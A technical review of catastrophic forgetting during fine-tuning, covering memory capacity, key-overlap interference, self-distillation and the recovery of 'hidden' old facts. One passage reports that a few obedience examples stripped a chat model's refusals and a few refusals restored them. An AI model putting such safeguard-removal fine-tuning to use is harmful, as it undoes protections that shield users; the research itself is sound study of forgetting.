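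The theorems describe how capacity grows with size better than they predict how much a given network can hold. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) compares networks trained by gradient descent with networks whose weights are set by a formula. The best formula-built network needed up to three times as many weights as a trained one to store the same number of facts. A baseline built with the neural tangent kernel, the approximation that Nichani and colleagues use in their proof, needed 15 to 63 times as many weights as the best formula-built network.

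### Common facts, rare facts and facts no longer trained

These results treat all facts as equally common. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti studied a linear memory in which the i-th most common fact appears with a probability proportional to i^(−β). *A Tale of Tails* (2024) gives their scaling law as

error ≈ T^(−(1 − 1/β)) + d^(−c),

where T is the number of training examples and c depends on how strongly the memory weights common facts relative to rare ones. If β is 2, four times as much data halves the part of the error that depends on T. More data can't reduce the part that depends on d, which comes from the limited size of the matrix.

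The law applies to a memory trained on one fixed mix of facts. Fine-tuning without replay removes the old facts from that mix. Errors on them add nothing to the training loss, so gradient descent doesn't correct those errors, however much room the memory has.

Cabannes, Simsek and Bietti analysed gradient descent on a single memory matrix. According to *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), they showed that learning and interference depend on how often each item appears and on the correlations between the vectors. Training may therefore fail to find weights that store a set of facts, even when the memory could hold them all.

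### About two bits per weight

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the capacity of language models directly. They trained models of many sizes on invented biographies of up to 20 million people. From each model's performance they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of weights.

Models based on GPT-2 stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, across a wide range of widths and depths. With only 100 appearances, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight. Models without feed-forward layers also came close to 2 bits after 1,000 appearances, which is further evidence that attention layers can store facts. Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits per weight.

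Irrelevant training text can greatly reduce capacity. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, a model that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge. With 1,000 appearances, the reduction was only a factor of 1.3. So a model can store 2 bits per weight under good conditions, but an actual model may hold much less.

Morris and colleagues estimated the capacity at about 3.6 bits per weight in 2025, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that capacity also grows in proportion to the number of weights when the training data has no statistical structure. In its experiments, larger models memorised sequences sooner, and models memorised a second dataset faster than the first. Zucchet and colleagues had similarly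 found that new groups of people became easier for their transformer to learn.

### The toy network is much closer to full

A network's load is the information it must store divided by its number of weights. We calculated the loads below from the published settings rather than measuring them, using about 59 bits for the six attributes of one person. For the toy network, we calculated a load for each of the two possible weight counts.

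| Network | Information to store | Weights | Load in bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, 8,192 old pairs | 40,200 bits | 24,064 or 32,768 | 1.7 or 1.2 |
| Toy, with 1,024 new pairs added | 45,200 bits | 24,064 or 32,768 | 1.9 or 1.4 |
| Transformer, 64,000 old people | 3.8 million bits | 44 million | 0.09 |
| Transformer, with 16,000 new people added | 4.7 million bits | 44 million | 0.11 |

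The higher toy figures are probably fairer, because the larger output matrix gives the network no extra freedom in choosing its 30 scores.

The toy network's load is therefore 14 to 19 times the transformer's. It is also close to Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per weight, although their figure comes from transformers and may not apply exactly to such a small network. Even if all the transformer's facts are in its feed-forward layers, which contain about 17 million weights, its load is 0.22, well below that figure.

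The difference in load weakens the comparison between the two networks. Facts in a heavily loaded memory interfere with each other more, so more of them are likely to have thin margins. This might be part of why the toy network forgets, but it should matter much less in the transformer. Yet the published plots suggest that the transformer forgot more than the toy network, despite its lower load.

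The celebrity experiment suggests that the transformer was not nearly full in practice, even though seeing each person only about 32 times could have limited how much it could store. If we treat accuracy as the share of facts stored, the celebrity model held about 5.4 million bits after fine-tuning, while storing the original 64,000 people and 4,000 new ones takes only 4 million. If that model had the usual 44 million weights, a network of this size had enough room for both groups.

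### A full memory would not have to lose so much

Even a full memory needs to lose only as much information as it gains. If old and new facts carry the same number of bits, each new fact should displace at most one old fact. The 1,024 new pairs in the largest toy run would then lower accuracy on the 8,192 old ones by at most 12.5 percentage points. Judging by the scale of the published plot, accuracy probably fell far more than that in the worst run.

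For the transformer, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 6% with 4,000 new people and 25% with 16,000. But most of the collapse came before the model had learned much about the new people, when their facts could hardly have taken up much space.

The mismatch is even larger in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, where Qwen2.5-1.5B lost about 15 points on known facts while learning 8,000 unknown ones. At a generous 20 bits each, the new facts contain 160,000 bits, or about 0.005% of what 1.5 billion weights could hold at 2 bits per weight. Nobody knows how full Qwen was beforehand, but fitting in so little information shouldn't require losing so many facts. Kaplan and colleagues also found almost no forgetting after training on a million facts about random identifiers, which should have needed much more space.

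Adding more new facts usually causes more forgetting, which is consistent with the capacity explanation. When Palit and colleagues fine-tuned their transformer with feed-forward layers on 125 or 250 new people, its accuracy on old facts stayed above 90%, but it collapsed with 500. In their attention-only transformer, however, some of the old facts came back while training on the new people continued. A shortage of space can't explain this recovery, since the model was storing more new facts as the old ones returned.

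### When capacity does limit learning

Lack of space matters more when the new material contains a lot of information. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a transformer with 6 million weights, one on 20 tokens per weight (about 120 million in total) and the other on 17,000 per weight (about 100 billion). They then fine-tuned both on Spanish text.

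They protected the old knowledge by replaying text that the model itself had generated before fine-tuning. The training objective was

L = L_new + λ L_replay,

where L_new is the ordinary loss on the new text and λ sets the strength of the protection. For L_replay they usually used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. It is zero if none of them has changed.

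With this penalty, the lightly trained model got better at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by losing some of its English. Marek and colleagues also trained the small model on various mixtures of the two languages until it stopped improving. It never reached a low loss on both, which is good evidence that it was short of space. The 1989 test of alternating between word lists was similar but had the opposite result.

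The models also forgot when they had spare capacity. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a great deal of English. With a strong penalty, they forgot less, but models that were too small or had trained for too long failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had started with the same loss, though replay made a bigger difference than size. Capacity therefore seems to set a minimum amount of forgetting, and fine-tuning without replay can cause much more.

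The learning rate also affected forgetting in models of the same size. Marek and colleagues trained several models to the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. The models fine-tuned at lower learning rates retained more English. A network of this size can therefore hold that much English along with the Spanish, so lack of space doesn't explain the extra forgetting at higher rates. The lower rates needed proportionally more steps, but replay allowed fast fine-tuning without much forgetting.

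Fine-tuning might damage heavily trained models because their weights are more sensitive to change, as well as fuller. Marek and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Springer and others, which found that longer pre-training can make models harder to fine-tune. Marek and colleagues also acknowledge that they inferred spare capacity from model size and loss and did not measure the information stored.

Replay also worked in larger models. A transformer with 205 million weights, fine-tuned on mathematical text, forgot least with the KL penalty, and replaying text it had generated worked as well as replaying its real training data. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The KL penalty almost eliminated its losses on tests of science and general knowledge, whether the replay text came from Llama or from another model's training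 data. But ordinary next-token training on the other model's data caused more forgetting than no replay at all, perhaps because Llama had to learn that data too.

### Rerunning the toy network at a lower load

Rerunning the toy experiment with more spare capacity would show whether the network's forgetting depends on being nearly full. To match the transformer's load of 0.09 bits per weight, the network would need either about 420 old pairs instead of 8,192, or about 5,000 hidden units instead of 256.

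Reducing the number of pairs would take less compute. But to keep the same proportion of new facts to old ones, the run with 128 new pairs would have to use only seven, so the new answers would be far more imbalanced. The network would also train on each old pair about 20 times as often in pre-training, unless that stage were shortened.

Adding hidden units is probably the better test of whether the memory is full, because it keeps the facts the same. But AdamW moves each weight by a similar amount whatever the network's width, so the same learning rate could change a wider network's output much more. The comparison should therefore use several learning rates and measure forgetting after the networks have learned the new pairs equally well.

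If the wider network still loses its old pairs within the first few hundred steps, the toy network doesn't need to be nearly full to behave like the transformer. If it doesn't, the toy network and the transformer probably forget for different reasons. Training the original 256-unit network on old and new pairs together from the start would show whether it can hold both sets.

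## Overlap between new and old keys as the cause of forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether key overlap causes forgetting in Qwen2.5-1.5B by varying how closely new names resembled old ones. They compared interference with two other explanations for forgetting.

One alternative is that fine-tuning changes the model's answering behaviour. Training on unknown facts rewards the model for giving answers it has no basis for, so it might start guessing on questions it used to answer correctly. The other alternative is that the model runs out of capacity and new facts push out old ones.

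If interference causes the forgetting, learning about a new place with a familiar-looking name should do more harm than learning about one with a strange name. The names should make little difference if the cause is a general habit of guessing or a shortage of space, though a shortage of space should cause more damage as the number of new facts grows.

### Invented cities and random identifiers

Every new fact in the experiment answered the question "Which country is X located in?", so the wording and the type of answer stayed the same and only the name changed.

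To make realistic names, the researchers split real place names into tokens and recombined first, middle and last tokens from different names. Bergamo and Pasadena, for example, gave Bergadena. They discarded any result that matched a real place. The other new places had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The researchers assigned each new place a random country, keeping the countries about equally common.

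The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to 1 million across runs. In every run, the model learned all the new facts and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly, so the runs did not differ in how well it had learned the new material. Forgetting was measured as the drop in accuracy on held-out real places from its peak during training.

Name-like keys caused a drop of several points even in the smaller runs, and a drop of 39 points with a million facts. Identifiers caused a drop of 0 to 4 points at every size.

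The researchers also varied the answers in the million-fact runs. The new places could belong to real countries, to invented countries with realistic names, or to random labels. These were the drops in accuracy on real places, in percentage points:

| New place names | Real countries | Invented countries | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-like | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Identifiers | 4 | 4 | 4 |

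The type of answer made almost no difference. A shortage of space does not easily explain these results, because a million random choices of country contain the same amount of information whether or not the places have realistic names.

The results also count against a general habit of guessing, but the habit could be selective. Every identifier starts with "Loc_", so the model could easily learn to guess only when that prefix appears. Bergadena lacks the prefix, so guessing about it might spread to real cities. A selective habit would therefore produce much the same table as interference.

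One way to tell them apart is to look at which wrong answers the model gives. If interference causes the forgetting, the model should tend to assign a forgotten city the country of the new place whose key is most similar to the city's. When Palit and colleagues' normalised memory got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the closest key twice as often as that of a random new fact. Making the same count in Qwen would be a good test of whether interference causes forgetting there.

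### Names that only partly resemble places

Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each realistic name with tokens from the identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine between the model's vectors for the new names and for real cities. They also trained a linear classifier on those vectors to recognise cities. Then they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 facts of each kind:

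| New place names | Average cosine with real cities | Probability of "city" from the classifier | Points lost on real places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The cosines come from the model's last layer, but the order was the same in every layer except the earliest ones. It also held in two repeats with fewer names. The classifier was less reliable. It gave the same order in one repeat and no clear order in the other, and it worked poorly in the middle layers.

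This is better evidence than the comparison of two extremes, because forgetting increased with similarity at each step, and the similarity existed before fine-tuning. However, replacing tokens changes more than the overlap, since it also makes the new names easier to tell apart from real ones.

Similar wording might also spread damage through attention. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* likewise presents evidence that errors spread mainly through shared wording, but it links them to changes in the model's attention to people's names. Adding a small amount of known material late in training restored the attention patterns and reduced the errors. Key overlap and attention could both contribute, and the place-name experiment measures only their combined effect.

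### From one training step to many

Kaplan and colleagues explain their results with the linear memory. As the one-step update showed, a training step on new fact j changes the score of answer y at an old key by

η × [u_y · (u_j − ū_j)] × ρ_j.

Here u_j is the new fact's answer vector, ū_j is the predicted mix and ρ_j is the key overlap. The bracketed term is the answer side, which is the same for every old fact, so only the overlap differs between them. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan's answer towards Greece more strongly than it pushes the answer of a place whose key is very different from Bergadena's.

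To see how M such changes add up, we first ignore the predicted mix. If y is the new fact's own answer, u_y · u_j equals 1 and the score of y changes by ηρ_j. Kaplan and colleagues assume that no two new facts share an answer, so this happens at most once for each answer. This systematic change, which they call the bias, therefore stays bounded as M grows.

All the other new facts affect y only because answer vectors are not exactly at right angles. If these vectors point in random directions, their inner products average zero with a variance of 1/d, as the overlaps of random keys do. The variances of the changes then add up to about

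η² (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_M²) / d = η² S / d.

S is the number of new facts times the mean squared overlap between their keys and the old key. When the predicted mix is included, the researchers prove an upper bound of the same form, Cη²S/d. The constant C depends on how much probability the model initially assigns to any single answer across all the new facts.

The model forgets the old fact if some competing answer gains more on the right one than m, the old fact's margin before fine-tuning. If the changes are roughly normally distributed, then

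probability of forgetting ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) ),

where g is a decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore increase with the learning rate, the number of new facts and their overlap with the old one, and decrease with the margin and the number of dimensions. Doubling every overlap has the same effect as quadrupling the number of new facts.

The prediction about margins fits the larger losses that Kaplan and colleagues found for partly known facts. But *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found no such pattern in a small set of facts from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of terms for what genes do. Before fine-tuning, a model correctly recalled the identifiers of 43 terms, and it lost 24 of them. Neither the model's latent knowledge of a term nor the term's frequency in the pre-training data significantly predicted the losses. With only 43 facts, a moderate effect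 of the margin would be easy to miss. Including a term in the fine-tuning data, however, made its loss 90% less likely.

### Assumptions that the experiments break

The derivation in Kaplan and colleagues' appendix assumes a small learning rate, fixed keys, one training step per new fact, random answer vectors, a limit on the total probability that any one answer receives across the new facts, and a normal distribution for the accumulated changes. The main argument uses a single memory matrix. An extension to several layers, each with its own keys, gives the same kind of law if the layers' contributions are independent. If they are not, it gives a weaker bound that still grows with the overlaps.

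Two further assumptions are that no two new facts share an answer and that the old fact's answer does not appear among the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments break both, since the new places share a limited set of countries with each other and with the real places. If there are about 200 countries, each one is the answer to about 5,000 of a million new facts.

Repeated answers matter because many new facts then push towards the same country, and C increases with the number of repetitions. The paper therefore claims that the bound increases with S only when the pattern of repetition stays the same.

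### The law against the paper's own numbers

We can test the law by calculating S from the published cosines. For 10,000 name-like keys, S is about 10,000 × 0.71², or 5,000. For a million identifiers, it is about 1,000,000 × 0.45², or 200,000. Under the law, the identifiers should cause more forgetting, but they caused less.

For a rough numerical comparison, suppose that every old fact has the same margin and that g is the tail of a normal distribution. One unknown constant remains, and we can set it so that the prediction matches the 10.3 points lost after learning 10,000 name-like facts. The values of S and the predictions below are our arithmetic, and only the last column comes from the experiments:

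| New facts | S | Predicted loss, in points | Measured loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 identifiers | 2,025 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 names, two tokens replaced | 3,364 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 names, one token replaced | 4,096 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 name-like | 5,041 | 10.3 (fitted) | 10.3 |
| 1,000,000 identifiers | 202,500 | 42 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 name-like | 504,100 | 45 | 39 |

The law does surprisingly well overall, but its prediction for the million identifiers is ten times too high. It also predicts almost no forgetting after 1,000 name-like facts, where the measured drop was probably a few points. Differences in margin between old facts could explain the second error, because the facts with the smallest margins would be forgotten first.

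Kaplan and colleagues say their law predicts orderings, not exact amounts, so the numerical errors alone would not count against it. But the identifiers also violate a predicted ordering. A cosine can't exceed 1, so S for 10,000 name-like keys can't exceed 10,000. For a million identifiers, S is at least 202,500, because the mean of the squared cosines is never smaller than the square of their mean. So with any decreasing g, the law predicts more forgetting from the identifiers than from the name-like keys, if the margins, learning rate and dimension are the same.

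Countries repeat 100 times as often among a million facts as among 10,000, so the condition about repeated answers technically puts this comparison outside what the appendix claims. However, the same condition would rule out using the law to explain why forgetting grows as name-like facts increase from 1,000 to a million, which is one of the law's main uses in the paper. More repetition also raises C, which increases the predicted damage from a million identifiers.

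Another defence is that Cη²S/d is only an upper bound on the variance, so an actual loss far below it is consistent with the bound. But then a larger S doesn't guarantee more forgetting.

Measuring the keys in a different layer might change the result. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the choice of layer doesn't matter because the prediction depends only on the ranking of the overlaps. That is true when the number of facts is fixed, but comparisons between 10,000 and a million facts also depend on the size of the overlaps. For the law to hold here, the identifiers' overlaps would have to be less than a tenth as large as the names'.

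### Subtracting the average key

Raw cosines may exaggerate the overlap that matters. If all the vectors in a layer point partly in the same direction, every pair has a sizeable cosine, even when the names have little in common.

We can separate the effect of this shared direction exactly. Let e_j be the error on new fact j (its answer vector minus the predicted mix), k_j its key and k̄ the average of all the new keys. If each fact contributes one step, the total change in the memory's output at an old key k_h is

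η Σ e_j (k_j · k_h) = η (Σ e_j)(k̄ · k_h) + η Σ e_j [(k_j − k̄) · k_h].

The first term on the right contains the average overlap multiplied by the sum of all the errors. As in the toy network's output layer, this term disappears if the errors sum to zero, however large the average overlap is. The rest depends on how much the overlap varies from one new fact to another. The S in the law should then be M times the variance of the overlaps instead of M times their mean square.

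Palit and colleagues provide some support for this correction. In the standard version of their normalised memory, a shared component gives every pair of keys an overlap of about 0.5, close to the 0.45 of Qwen's identifiers. The shared component pushed old facts towards one half of the vocabulary when all the new answers came from that half, but only a tenth as strongly when the new answers came from the whole vocabulary. So a high average overlap can do little harm if the new answers are balanced, as they roughly were in the place-name experiment.

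The correction might fix the ordering. Identifiers all have the same format, so the model may represent them similarly, and each would then overlap with Milan by nearly the same amount. Realistic names probably vary more, since Bergadena shares a token with Bergamo but not with Milan. For a million identifiers to rank below 10,000 names, the standard deviation of the identifiers' overlaps would have to be less than a tenth of the names'. That is a demanding condition, but it would be easy to check with vectors like those Kaplan and colleagues extracted.

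The runs with random labels as answers are harder to explain this way. In those runs, every new fact pushes the model towards labels and away from countries, so the errors don't cancel and the average overlap should matter. Yet the identifiers caused a loss of only 4 points. If the training data also contained known places, as in the main experiments, those examples may have taught the model to keep giving countries for real names. Subtracting the average key could be part of fixing the law, but the law would also need to account for the other training data.

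### Learning new facts while keeping the old answers

Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting with self-distillation, a method that penalises the model for moving away from its own earlier predictions. They first trained Qwen on known facts for one pass through the data, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy. They then trained the model on known and unknown facts with the objective

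L = L_task + λ KL(frozen copy ‖ current model).

Marek and colleagues used a similar KL penalty but computed it on replayed text. Kaplan and colleagues computed theirs on the fine-tuning examples, so they needed no additional data.

The model can learn new facts while staying close to a frozen copy that doesn't know them. Let q be the probability the copy gives to the right answer. For a single answer, with λ = 1 and a plain KL penalty, the total loss is lowest when the current model gives the right answer a probability of (1 + q)/2 and every other answer half the probability the copy gives it. Greece therefore gets at least 50% for Bergadena, while the other countries keep their relative probabilities. Ordinary training would keep pushing Greece towards 100%.

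The default setting also divides all scores by a temperature of 0.5 before computing the penalty. This changes the exact split, but the right answer still gets the largest share.

In the experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, self-distillation cut the loss on held-out facts from 15 points to about 2. The researchers compared self-distillation with several methods that restrict changes to the weights, using the best setting they found for each:

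| Method | Held-out old facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Strong weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes more heavily in weights that seem important for old knowledge. That importance was estimated from a sample of known facts because Qwen's original training data wasn't available. A stronger penalty raised accuracy on the old facts to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices that add to them.

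The linear memory suggests why limiting weight changes helps so little. The size of the change from one new fact is

η × |u_j − ū_j| × |k_j|,

where the vertical bars mean the length of a vector. No old key appears in this expression. A penalty on the size of the change therefore discourages a harmless update as much as an equally large one that alters the answer for Milan. The KL penalty instead acts on the model's predictions, where the interference appears.

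However, the KL penalty doesn't involve Milan directly either, because the held-out places are not in the training data. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the protection carries over because held-out subjects have keys similar to those in training. Much of the protection may also come from the known facts in each batch, since keeping the model's predictions on them unchanged is a form of replay. Applying the penalty only to the unknown facts would show how much of the protection depends on this replay.

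The penalty needs to cover only the most plausible answers. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, restricting it to the 76 tokens to which the frozen copy gave the highest probability at each position reduced forgetting to about 3 points, as the full penalty did. Those tokens make up 0.05% of the vocabulary but more than 90% of the probability. Using 76 random tokens instead left forgetting at about 10 points, the same as without self-distillation, and so did penalizing the distance from earlier weights.

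Self-distillation helped partly known facts even more. In the two larger models, accuracy on these facts ended at roughly 62–65%, compared with 45–49% after ordinary fine-tuning. Self-distillation also helped on the Alpaca instructions, where held-out accuracy ended at 85.2% instead of 79.5%, and the model followed instructions about as well.

### How far the old keys moved

Kaplan and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changed the model's internal vectors for held-out places. They took the vector at the last token of each place's name in layer 14 of 28 and calculated one minus the cosine between its values before and after training.

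This drift reached about 5% in the first pass through the data, whether the model was learning identifiers, name-like places, or name-like places with self-distillation. The researchers attribute this initial drift to learning the question format. Drift then stayed near 5% for identifiers and for self-distillation, but rose to about 11% for name-like places without self-distillation. This was also the only condition with substantial forgetting, which is consistent with interference between similar names.

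This drift is also a problem for the forgetting law, which treats these vectors as fixed keys. A drift of 11% corresponds to a turn of about 27 degrees. Some of the forgetting may therefore come from old keys that no longer match what the memory stored, as well as from new facts written into the memory.

In a linear memory with unrelated keys, rotating the old keys by that much would lower the right answer's score by only about 11%. That would matter mainly for facts whose right answer barely outscores the others, unless the old keys moved towards other stored keys. The cosine between held-out and new places fell by about 0.09 during ordinary fine-tuning, so on average the old keys didn't move towards those of the new places.

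Kaplan and colleagues also tracked the cosines between pairs of held-out places, which changed by an average of 0.07 under ordinary fine-tuning and 0.02 under self-distillation. They conclude that the old vectors moved relative to one another instead of moving as a block.

The measurement doesn't quite show this, because moving vectors as a block also changes the angles between them. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose cosine is 0.8, even though the difference between the two vectors hasn't changed. To separate a shared shift from changes in individual vectors, we would need to subtract the average change from every old vector and measure what is left.

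## A shared shift that hides old facts without erasing them

In October 2026, Palit and colleagues separated the two parts of the change in this way, first in a memory with two matrices and then in transformers. They found that the common shift, which moves all the old facts' hidden vectors together, can block recall of most old facts within a few dozen steps, but further training on the same new facts can partly undo the shift. The changes specific to each fact build up slowly, and the training does not reverse them.

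### Knowledge that survives a drop in recall

Psychologists have distinguished stored memories from accessible ones since at least 1966. Palit and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kotha and others, in which a different prompt restored abilities that a language model seemed to have lost.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) named this kind of forgetting in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. One of their examples comes from safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted every harmful request in a standard test. After ten training passes over ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, it resisted none. Ten passes over ten refusals then brought its resistance back to about 99% of requests. Safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples, and ten refusals could hardly have replaced all of that training, so most of what the model had learned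 must have survived.

They also ran a controlled test in which a model read invented biographies of 100,000 people, learned to answer questions about them, and then trained on questions about 20,000 new people. Its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps of this last stage. To find out what remained, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from many points in training, trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end scored 96%.

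The retraining did not include the tested answers, so the model must have kept them. But the retraining used half of the old questions, so it doesn't show that a few examples would always restore the rest.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. They think the lowest layers are especially important. Freezing those layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to as much as 44%, while keeping 20% of the old data for replay raised it to 77%. They also saw the main direction of the model's internal vectors turn early in the last stage and later turn back, ending close to where it began. Task alignment reasonably describes what the model lost, but it doesn't explain why that direction turned or why it turned back.

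### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit and colleagues tracked forgetting over time in their attention-only transformer. They divided the original people into set A, whose answers come from one half of the possible answers, and set B, whose answers come from the other half. They fine-tuned the model on 500 new people, without replay, in two separate runs.

When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from B's half, the model still recalled most of B, but its recall of A fell to 12% by about step 50. Recall of A then partly recovered, although the model never saw set A again, before gradually declining to 29% by step 1,200.

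A transformer that also had feed-forward layers went through the same stages less severely. Its recall of A fell to 53% at step 30, recovered to 93%, then fell to 73% by step 1,200. When the new answers came from both halves, it still recalled 94% of the old facts after 1,000 steps.

Each batch contained 256 biographies, so after 50 steps the model had been trained on about 26 biographies of each new person. It had still learned fewer than half of the new facts.

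At the lowest point of the attention-only model's collapse, the right answer still ranked first for 86% of the facts in A if we ignore the answers in B's half. Each half contains between about 64 and 110 possible answers, so chance would give around 1%. Most of the old associations were therefore intact, but answers from B's half were outranking the right ones.

### A memory with two matrices and a normalisation step

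To explain these stages, Palit and colleagues built a smaller model, the normalised memory. Each fact i has the key

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i,

where μ is a unit vector that all the keys share, e_i is a random unit vector that belongs to that fact alone, and α determines how much the keys have in common. In a transformer, the shared part could come from the question, since every question about a university has similar wording, and the individual part from the person's name.

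The memory multiplies the key by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden vector h. It then rescales h to length √d, a step called RMS normalisation, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂ to get one score for each answer. The main experiments use d = 128, α = 0.5 and 32 answers, split into two halves of 16. Set A, set B and the set of new facts contain 128 facts each, and the new facts' answers all come from B's half. The memory first learns A and B to at least 99% accuracy, then trains on the new facts alone.

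Unlike the 2025 toy network, this memory is far from full. The 256 old facts contain 5 bits each, or 1,280 bits in total. If the hidden vector has 128 entries, as the rescaling implies, the two matrices have 20,480 weights and the load is about 0.06 bits per weight, lower than in the 2025 transformer. The memory also learns by plain gradient descent, so AdamW's running averages can't cause any sudden damage.

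Recall of A nevertheless fell to 17%, returned to about 55% after 1,000 steps, and had slipped to 51% after 5,000. Removing any of three ingredients changed this course:

| Version of the memory | What happened to recall of A |
|---|---|
| Standard | Collapse, partial recovery, slow erosion |
| Keys share less | Slower collapse, and only gradual forgetting when they share nothing |
| New answers come from both halves | Only gradual forgetting |
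| No normalisation, or a ReLU in its place | Collapse without recovery |

The first two changes removed the collapse, while the third removed only the recovery. This suggests that shared keys and concentrated answers hide the old facts and that normalisation brings them back.

### Why the old facts move together

Suppose the memory takes a training step on n new facts. Let δ_b be the gradient of new fact b's loss with respect to its hidden vector, so that moving the vector in the direction −δ_b reduces the loss. The step changes W₁ by a sum of outer products, one for each new fact, and moves the hidden vector of an old fact a by

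Δh_a = −(η/n) Σ (k_b · k_a) δ_b.

The first layer of the toy network follows the same rule, but the overlaps are much larger. The shared part of the keys contributes α to each overlap, and the random parts add a little noise. With α = 0.5 and 128 dimensions, the overlaps are about 0.5, give or take 0.08.

If we replace every overlap by α, the sum becomes an average:

Δh_a ≈ −η α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the mean error over the new facts. Nothing on the right depends on which old fact we chose, so every old hidden vector moves in the same direction by the same amount. In simulations, this approximation was within 16% of the actual movement until the end of the collapse.

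The mean error is large because the new answers are all in B's half. The memory has learned answers from both halves, so at first it divides its predictions for unfamiliar keys between them. Every new fact therefore requires a push towards B's half. Each also requires a push towards its own answer within that half, but these pushes mostly cancel in the average.

A new fact's own hidden vector moves by approximately

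Δh_b ≈ −η (δ_b/n + α δ̄).

With 128 new facts, the fact's own error has a weight of 1/128 and the mean error has a weight of 0.5, which is 64 times as large. The mean error is shorter than a typical individual error because the individual errors partly cancel, so its advantage is smaller than 64-fold. If the mean is a quarter as long, the advantage is 16-fold. The memory still learns what the new facts have in common well before it learns which answer belongs to which key. This could be why old facts collapse before the new ones are learned.

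### How the shift hides an answer

Before normalisation, moving all the hidden vectors by the same amount adds the same set of numbers to the answer scores of every old fact. Here, this raises the scores of answers in B's half above those in A's half. The answers in B's half then outscore the old answers for a whole set of facts at once, as Kyoto outscored Rotterdam for one fact in the earlier example.

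At the lowest point of the collapse, 82% of the memory's answers for A came from the wrong half. Yet for 93% of the facts in A, the right answer still ranked first within its own half. The shift did little damage to the facts in B because it raised the scores of their answers by roughly the same amount.

Normalisation first makes the collapse worse. As the hidden vectors move in the same direction, they become more alike (their average cosine similarity rose from 0.06 to 0.54). Rescaling them to a fixed length then shrinks the part of each vector that distinguishes it from the others, by about a third in the simulations.

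To test whether the old facts were still stored, Palit and colleagues removed the part of the change in W₁ that acts on μ and left everything else as trained, including W₂. This raised recall of A from 17% to 100% at the bottom of the collapse, and from 55% to 91% after about 1,000 steps. The edit used no information about any particular old fact, so the associations must have survived in the weights.

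### Why normalisation withdraws the shift

Normalisation fixes the total length of the hidden vector, so the individual part must shrink when the shared part grows. If the shared part has length s and the individual part has length σ, the individual part has a relative length of σ/√(s² + σ²) after normalisation. This is 0.71 when s equals σ, and 0.45 when s is twice σ.

At the start of fine-tuning, the memory gives wrong answers for the new facts with high confidence. Suppose a new fact's individual part, at full length, puts the right answer 3 points behind. The deficit falls to 2.1 points when s equals σ and to 1.3 when s is twice σ. A larger shift reduces the loss, so gradient descent increases the shift.

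Once the memory has learned the new fact, its individual part puts the right answer 3 points ahead. A shift of twice σ now cuts that lead to 1.3 points, while a shift of σ leaves it at 2.1, so gradient descent shrinks the shift.

Old and new facts both have μ in their keys, so W₁'s effect on μ changes the answers for both. Removing the shift to improve the new answers therefore also uncovers the old ones.

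We can write this as an equation by defining two margins. Take a direction in the space of hidden vectors and find the score it gives the right answer. Then subtract the average score it gives all the answers, weighted by the model's current probabilities. For the shared direction, call the result γ_sh, averaged over the new facts. For the new facts' individual directions, call it γ_ind. If all new facts have the same s and σ, the combined margin is

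M = √d (s γ_sh + σ γ_ind) / √(s² + σ²).

Gradient descent changes s at a rate of α times the derivative of M with respect to s, with the probabilities held fixed. Working out the derivative gives the equation that Palit and colleagues derive:

ds/dt = α √d σ (σ γ_sh − s γ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2).

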